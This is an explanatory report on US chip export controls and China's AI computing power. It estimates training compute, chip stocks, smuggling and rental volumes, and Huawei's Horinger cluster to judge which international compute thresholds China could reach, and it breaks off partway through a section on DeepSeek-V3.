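# US chip export controls and China's interest in an international compute threshold

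## What are the US chip controls, and what is a compute threshold?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These chip controls are one way to influence who can build powerful AI, and an international agreement would be another. Many proposals for such an agreement rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer may not train a model, or may train it only with permission.

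Chip controls and compute thresholds interact because training AI models requires chips. A country with too few chips to reach a given threshold gives up little by accepting it, and may gain if the threshold holds back a rival that has more. A country that expects to catch up, or that can do more with less computation, might see the same threshold differently. So it is hard to say whether China would want a low threshold, a high one or none without knowing what the controls deny it and what a threshold would forbid.

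### Counting the computation in a training run

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. This takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. Chip specifications use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, so the amount of computation is often confused with the speed of a chip.

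Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a standard language model a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change, given the error in the prediction, takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training a small model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

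Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out most of the computation used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, because it doesn't count the computation needed to generate those attempts. Whoever drafts a threshold has to decide whether such stages count towards the total.

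Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for rough conversions between FLOP and chips, can do at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A real training run might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At that rate, one H100 delivers about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Training the small model above would take 250 chips ten days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 chips for 100 days or 14,500 for 200.

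### Caps, licences and reports

Rules differ in what they require above a compute threshold. A cap prohibits any run above the threshold. A licensing threshold allows such a run only if a regulator approves it first, so its effect depends heavily on who the regulator is and how often it approves runs. A reporting threshold is much weaker, since the developer only has to tell the government about the run.

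The EU and the US have both set compute thresholds in domestic law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the model's developer. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule forbids a training run or requires approval for one, so an international cap would be much stricter even if it used one of the same numbers.

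A compute threshold binds a state if it is lower than the amount of compute that state could or would otherwise use to train a model. For example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would bind a country whose developers plan training runs of 10^28 FLOP, but would not yet bind a country whose largest computing cluster can only manage 10^26 FLOP.

### What the chip controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls. It lists items that require a licence when supplied to certain destinations or buyers, or for certain uses. The requirement also covers resale between foreign countries and some goods that foreign factories make with US technology. This matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the recent disputes, in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to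 China* (2026).

The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP and more memory.

Other rules are meant to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) covers Chinese plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Anyone supplying equipment to these plants needs a licence, as does any US person who helps them. BIS also controls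 high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory, because a Chinese firm with a good processor design still can't build a competitive AI chip without it. The newest rules cover remote access, where a Chinese company rents computing power in a data centre abroad without importing a chip.

BIS decides licence applications together with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which sets how officials approach an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, without a default. BIS can therefore loosen or tighten the controls a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing which chips need a licence, as it did in January 2026.

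### From the first rules to remote access

BIS announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. The chipmaking equipment restrictions applied from that day, the limits on US persons from 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer rules from 21 October. In this first version, a chip needed a licence only if it crossed a performance threshold and exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips, left their processing power largely unchanged, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800.

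BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023, with the chip rule taking effect on 16 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), link speed no longer mattered, and a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density. Performance density is processing power relative to chip area, and limiting it makes it harder to get round the rule with many small, strong chips. For some chips just below the limits, exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. A company with its head office or ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever in the world it wanted the chips. BIS also asked for comments on cloud providers at the time, but took three years to act on the issue.

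The next package, issued on 2 December 2024, targeted chip production. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it wanted to further impair China's capability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. The package introduced the new controls on HBM, which formally took effect the same day, though a BIS bulletin, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), gave 31 December as the compliance date for most provisions. BIS also added 140 Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean entities to its Entity List, a register of parties that face special licence requirements, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

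The Trump administration tightened the controls and then loosened them. Nvidia had designed a chip called the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits, with a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's. On 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. On 14 July, the company said that the government had promised to grant the licences. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes this as a quiet reversal after just three months.

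The H200 decision was a much bigger step. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The government collects this fee, often called a revenue share, as a tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the 25% before they go on to China.

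The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. It moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review: those with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just fits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. To get the friendlier review, an exporter has to meet a list of conditions, among them these:

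- The sale delays no order from a US customer, and it takes no foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for US users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of what US customers have received of the same product.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that nobody on a prohibited list can rent the chips from it.
- An independent laboratory in the United States, with no ties to the parties, confirms the performance of every shipment, though it may do so from a sample.

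The exporter must also name any remote users headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries. The presumption of denial still applies to resale from a third country and to sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

A House committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. AsiaOne reported that Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000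 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

That same week the government addressed the renting of chips. The 2023 rules stopped a Chinese company from buying controlled chips for a subsidiary abroad without a licence, but did not clearly stop it from using the same chips in somebody else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies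 from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,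 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the transaction.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a significant volume is more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work together as a unit. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which at 40% of their top speed would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. Without the supplier needing a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power from any one such facility for small models and for running finished ones, but far too little for a competitive frontier training run. It could in principle stay below the limit at each of many unconnected sites, but a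 large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites to do this would probably make them count as one.

As of December 2026 the remote-access rule is in force, but it may still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, so litigation or revision seems possible. The older licence requirements for chips, chipmaking tools and HBM continue. The case-by-case policy for the H200 also appears to remain in place, though Nvidia is not using it. BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced.

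### Why restrict chips, and why sell some anyway

This back and forth reflects two ideas in Washington about what the controls are for.

The older idea is to keep the largest possible lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a mainly military case for the rules in 2022, citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. Yet the rules cover every Chinese buyer, including civilian ones such as online retailers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces, so controls that single out military buyers can't work. That reasoning leads to targeting the Chinese AI industry as a whole, and CSIS read the 2022 rules as an attempt to strangle the industry by cutting off its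 high-end chips.

The language has since become more direct. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. On this view, even older chips shrink the lead, because a developer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

The second idea is to sell China chips that stay a step behind the best. Supporters argue that if Nvidia can't supply Chinese companies, they will buy AI chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Huawei would then have money to improve its products and more programmers writing software for them. Selling older Nvidia chips would keep those customers on American technology while reserving the newest generation for US companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for the Bureau of Industry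 and Security, said in a bureau statement on the January rule that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an April interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The two camps disagree mostly about Huawei. If Huawei can't produce many good chips for years, a refusal to sell leaves a real hole in China's computing power, and the case for the largest lead is strong. If Huawei could fill the hole quickly, a refusal buys little time and gives away a market. Both camps have reason to support the controls on chipmaking tools and HBM, since these are what keep Huawei small. (Selling older chips to keep customers away from Huawei makes little sense if Huawei can buy everything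 it needs to make better ones.)

The events of 2026 count against the second idea. Washington offered the H200, but Beijing kept most of them out because it wanted to depend less on American technology. If Beijing will protect the market for its own chipmakers anyway, US willingness to sell does little to hold Huawei back. This isn't conclusive, since sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter are large and the Chinese companies plainly wanted more. But it does suggest that the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies want different things from the controls, which makes it harder to speak of "China's interest" as a single thing.

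### One country's chips, everyone's training runs

Chip controls limit one country's access to the chips used for training, while a compute threshold limits the size of everyone's training runs. The United States imposes the controls alone and can change them in a week, as it did with the remote-access rule. They leave American developers free to train whatever they can afford. A threshold in an international agreement would need China's consent and would bind American developers too. Chip owners could still use their chips for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, or for any number of training runs below the threshold.

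The controls limited some Chinese internet companies to about 10,000 H200s each, rather than 100,000, but they don't limit how long the companies can run them. On the assumptions used above, one of these companies with no other chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in a little under ten months. A cap at 10^25 would constrain both this company and an American competitor with ten times the chips, which would reach the cap in three days. A cap at 10^27 would have no practical effect on the Chinese company, which would need eight years to reach it, but the competitor would reach it in under ten months.

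## How much computing power do the controls leave China?

Ten thousand H200s for one internet company is a small part of China's computing power. Rough estimates put the stock in China at two to three million H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Chinese companies rent perhaps another million abroad. The United States has around ten times as much as China holds at home.

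But a compute threshold applies to a single training run, and a national total says little about how large a run can get. It helps to keep four quantities apart:

- The national stock is every AI chip in the country, whoever owns it.
- The largest cluster is the greatest number of chips in one place that can work on one model.
- The largest training run is the number of FLOP a developer gets out of a cluster over weeks or months.
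- Inference compute is the share of the chips that runs finished models for users.

A country could have millions of chips spread over hundreds of sites and still be unable to train a very large model. A company with a huge cluster might use most of it to serve customers.

### The national stock

About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The method relies on customs records and works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weak models. It also puts the US share of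 new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the imbalance is growing.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older estimate, was based on clusters instead of shipments. It used public information on more than 500 systems and found about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The methods are too different to conclude that China's share fell from 15% to 10%, but both estimates show that its share is small.

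Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. On those figures, China had just under 2 million H100e and the world a little over 20 million, around 16 million of them in the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Nvidia alone would produce about as much computing power in 2026 as the whole world had at the start of the year. By the end of 2026, China should have close to 3 million H100e within its borders and the United States more than 30 million.

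These figures depend on the smuggling estimate, which is very uncertain. The unit, H100e, also overstates China's computing power. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, analysts calculate a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. This ignores memory and software, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

### Where the chips come from

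Legal purchases have added less than the sums of money suggest. Before the licence requirement of April 2025, Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of the weakened H20, but the whole lot came to only about 220,000 H100e. The H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, but few have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales. The 600,000 that AsiaOne placed in Hong Kong would matter much more. If Beijing let them in, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will make in all of 2026. (That number may be too high. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia took in one quarter pays for only 80,000.)

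Chinese firms also stocked up before the rules tightened. When the December 2024 controls took effect, they held more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. TSMC had also supplied 2.9 million logic dies, which do the chips' computing, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Much of what counts as Chinese production so far therefore consists of foreign logic dies and memory packaged as Huawei chips.

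Smuggling is harder to measure, and Epoch AI's study estimated it in two ways. The first started with chips that, according to prosecutors and journalists, had left the legitimate supply chain. These cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, mostly from two cases involving servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The study then scaled up the total by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, though it treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. The second method multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The results were 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, which combine to the 660,000 above, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

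The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about trade that nobody has observed. Other evidence suggests that the volume is at least large. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports of them to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimated in *No Red Flags* (December 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so this would be about a million H100e, or more if many of the chips are newer. That is above Epoch AI's median, but it also covers most of another year.

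Renting may supply even more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese companies' remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before the remote-access rule, and now looks doubtful unless BIS grants many licences. One rental company, Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, put servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of the chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. It later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

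Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. By the estimates above, the share is about 44% (660,000 smuggled and 1 million rented, out of perhaps 3.8 million in all). If that is right, enforcement against smugglers and the new rule on renting threaten a much larger share of China's supply than any decision about H200 licences.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. That is about the delay one would expect if a lab lost half its compute and kept training models of the same size. This is only one company's expectation, and a company that owns more chips in China would suffer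 less. Moonshot may also have other options, since it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, though Moonshot disputes this.

### The largest cluster: Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public evidence on a large Chinese cluster comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips there, so they estimated it from satellite images, mainly by looking at the cooling equipment.

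The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, and all of it turns into heat. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye ruled them out, which left four buildings. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated how much heat each building could get rid of, and therefore how much power its computers could use, for a total of 286 megawatts.

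Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then looked for signs that the four buildings were running. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" on the fans, caused by the blades moving as the picture was taken. Three of the buildings appeared to be in operation, and Epoch AI expected the fourth to follow by December. Reported figures for the area suggest that operators fill only about 76% of the racks. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts.

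Satellite images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the campus has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They checked this against Huawei's sales and found that the campus would have used about 11% of all 910Cs, which seems plausible for one of the company's flagship sites.

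SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times Horinger's computing power. Cottier and Bye searched for larger sites in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger: another Huawei campus at Wuhu and the data-centre company VNET's campus at Bayin Ulanqab. Horinger is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the largest Chinese cluster, unless a much larger one is hidden. It may overstate what one developer can use, because the campus probably serves many customers and outsiders don't know whether chips in different zones can work on the same model.

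The gap between the largest sites looks likely to grow. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have about 104,000 H100e when its fourth building opens and 141,000 in early 2028. It also reports that the record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued until early 2028, the record would be about 5 million H100e, and Horinger would have fallen from 7% of the record to 3%. Chinese companies have other large projects. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. But each of these chips is equivalent to only about half an H100, so the project would be roughly the size of Horinger.

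### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Huawei is short of good chips and the memory they need. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are rated about seven times as fast, Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

HBM is the tightest constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 will use up the foreign stockpile and the HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use HBM smuggled more recently. The remaining 750,000, a version called the 950PR, probably use slower, cheaper memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend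 on smuggling and on HBM from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC. Epoch AI thinks that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

China's chips also lag behind Nvidia's. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature process. This is probably why the dies in Huawei's new flagship, the 950, are smaller than those in its predecessor, the 910C, many of which came from TSMC. As a result, the 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 0.5 H100e against 0.76.

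Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same work. The figures for Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.8 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, which draws roughly 140 kilowatts in total. The next building at Horinger, which will use the 950, looks even less efficient. Epoch AI projects that it will add 37,000 H100e and draw 135 more megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e.

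China can probably supply the extra electricity that its less efficient chips need. Plentiful power makes those chips cheaper to run, but it doesn't ease the shortage of them. Yew and Wen (2026) write in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that the country's enormous build-out of power generation could help it narrow the gap. An American company that has to wait years for a grid connection needs efficient chips, whereas a Chinese company with plenty of power can run more of the inefficient ones, if it can get them. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, which is not much for a country that adds several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year. But it would also need 1.5 million chips, and by the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 in total.

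### Which thresholds can China reach?

At 40% of top speed, as before, one H100e performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over a 90-day training run, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing a threshold by this number gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days. The table also shows how long the run would take if it used all of Horinger or Colossus 2.

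| Training compute | H100e needed for a 90-day run | Time at Horinger (81,000 H100e) | Time at Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 1 year | 4 weeks |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million | 10 years | 8 months |

China can clearly reach 10^25 FLOP despite the controls, and many of its companies could do so on their own. It can also reach 10^26 FLOP. Even if Horinger has the equivalent of only 36,000 H100s, the bottom of the interval, it could reach that total in 80 days. Doing so in 90 days with Huawei's 910Cs would take about 42,000 chips, a small part of those already sold.

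The controls start to matter a great deal at 10^27. Horinger would need a year for a run that size, and few developers would tie up a whole campus for that long on a model that would be out of date by the time training finished. Doing it in 90 days would take about 420,000 910Cs in one place, nearly half of all those sold by March 2026. China has enough chips in total but doesn't seem to have that many together. Smuggled chips help less here than their number suggests, because many arrive in small lots. One vendor told journalists of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another of a single order for 2,000. A company can use such lots for inference or modest training runs, but not easily for one enormous run.

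Renting chips was perhaps the most promising way for a Chinese lab to reach 10^27 soon. If the missing part of Megaspeed's fleet resembles the rest, its 136,000 chips were mostly recent and equivalent to about 300,000 H100e, almost exactly the amount needed to reach 10^27 in a 90-day run. The chips were spread across several data centres, so no single customer could have used them all for one model. But a foreign cloud company could in principle have built one large site for a Chinese lab with the same money. The November rule now requires a licence for anything close to that size.

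A run of 10^28 FLOP is out of reach for now. In 90 days it would take more chips than China has.

All these figures depend on how well the chips work together, and 40% may be too high for Huawei's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. At 20%, Horinger could still reach 10^26 in ten weeks, but 10^27 would take two years, which is impractical.

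These are ceilings, and actual training runs are usually smaller because labs need much of their compute for experiments and for users. Most labs no longer publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders know less about the largest run than about the largest cluster. The latest evidence that a reader can check is from December 2024, when DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model and of its training data. The formula from the previous section (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that model. On the same assumptions as the table, the ceiling for a 90-day run is now about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at Horinger (range 1.1 to 4.4 × 10^26) and about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP at Colossus 2.

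### Chips for running models

Inference uses the same chips as training, and companies rarely disclose how they divide them, so there are no good separate totals for inference and training in either country. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Counting H100e therefore misses much of what newer chips can do for users.

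China's position is somewhat better in inference than in training. Much of inference depends on how quickly a chip can read from memory, and Huawei lags Nvidia less in memory speed than in arithmetic. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI expects its output, measured by total memory speed, to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Inference is also easy to split across many sites, so small batches of smuggled chips are useful for it.

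Some users of Chinese models don't need chips in China. Many of the best Chinese models have downloadable weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Bresnick argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Chips are scarce within China, however. Shilov reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) that Huawei has shelved foreign sales of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make. Chinese companies can't train new models on chips that are busy serving customers.

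### Will the gap widen or close?

Most recent forecasts expect the gap to widen. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects Huawei's computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), in which Huawei makes the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026 and the United States makes 6.89 million. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, Huawei's output would be at most 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Even analysts who agree that the gap will widen differ on its size. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a widening gap as the intended result of combining controls that hold back China's supply with a push by the United States and its partners to build as much as they can.

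One reason to think China could catch up is its growing capacity to make chips. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, many times what Huawei uses now. Hart reports that the Chinese government has a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030 and plans $532 billion of investment over five years. That target equals about 5 to 10 million H100e, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and Nvidia will make more than twice as much in 2026 alone. Jensen Huang has also described China as close behind. Epoch AI replied in 2025 that Chinese chips may be catching up on paper, but that low production and poor software hold them back.

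These forecasts differ mainly in how fast they assume China can make HBM. Judged by logic dies alone, China's industry could soon supply the whole country, but forecasts that count memory find that most of those dies would have no HBM to go with them. The memory-based forecasts seem more reliable for now, because a die without enough memory isn't a usable AI chip, and Huawei's decision to put slower memory in half of its 2026 production is hard to explain unless HBM is very scarce. The shortage could ease within a few years. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China makes 18 times as much HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, as much in a year as the whole United States had at the end of 2025. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

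American policy could close part of the gap much sooner. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any, but less than 4 times as much if it sold China the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell. CFR calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Forecasts of a widening gap therefore assume that the United States will keep withholding its best chips or that China will keep blocking their import.

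Whether China can reach a compute threshold depends more on how many chips it can put in one place than on its share of the world's chips. A fixed threshold gets easier to reach as Huawei's production grows. In the pessimistic forecast for 2028, Huawei makes 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, but that is still about 1 million H100e a year. A third of that output in a single cluster could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

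## How far does efficient training make up for fewer chips?

A country short of chips can try to make up for it with training efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Chinese developers have become very good at improving it. When DeepSeek roughly matched leading American models with a training run that it said cost under $6 million, some commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

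Efficient training only partly makes up for fewer chips. It has helped Chinese developers keep their lag behind the best American models to roughly half a year. But American developers can use the same methods on far more chips, and a Chinese lab still needs chips to run experiments and serve its users. Rising efficiency is a bigger problem for a compute threshold than for export controls, because a threshold fixed in FLOP permits better models every year.

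### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rules. In the company's own tests, V3 beat the other models with downloadable weights and did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models at the time.

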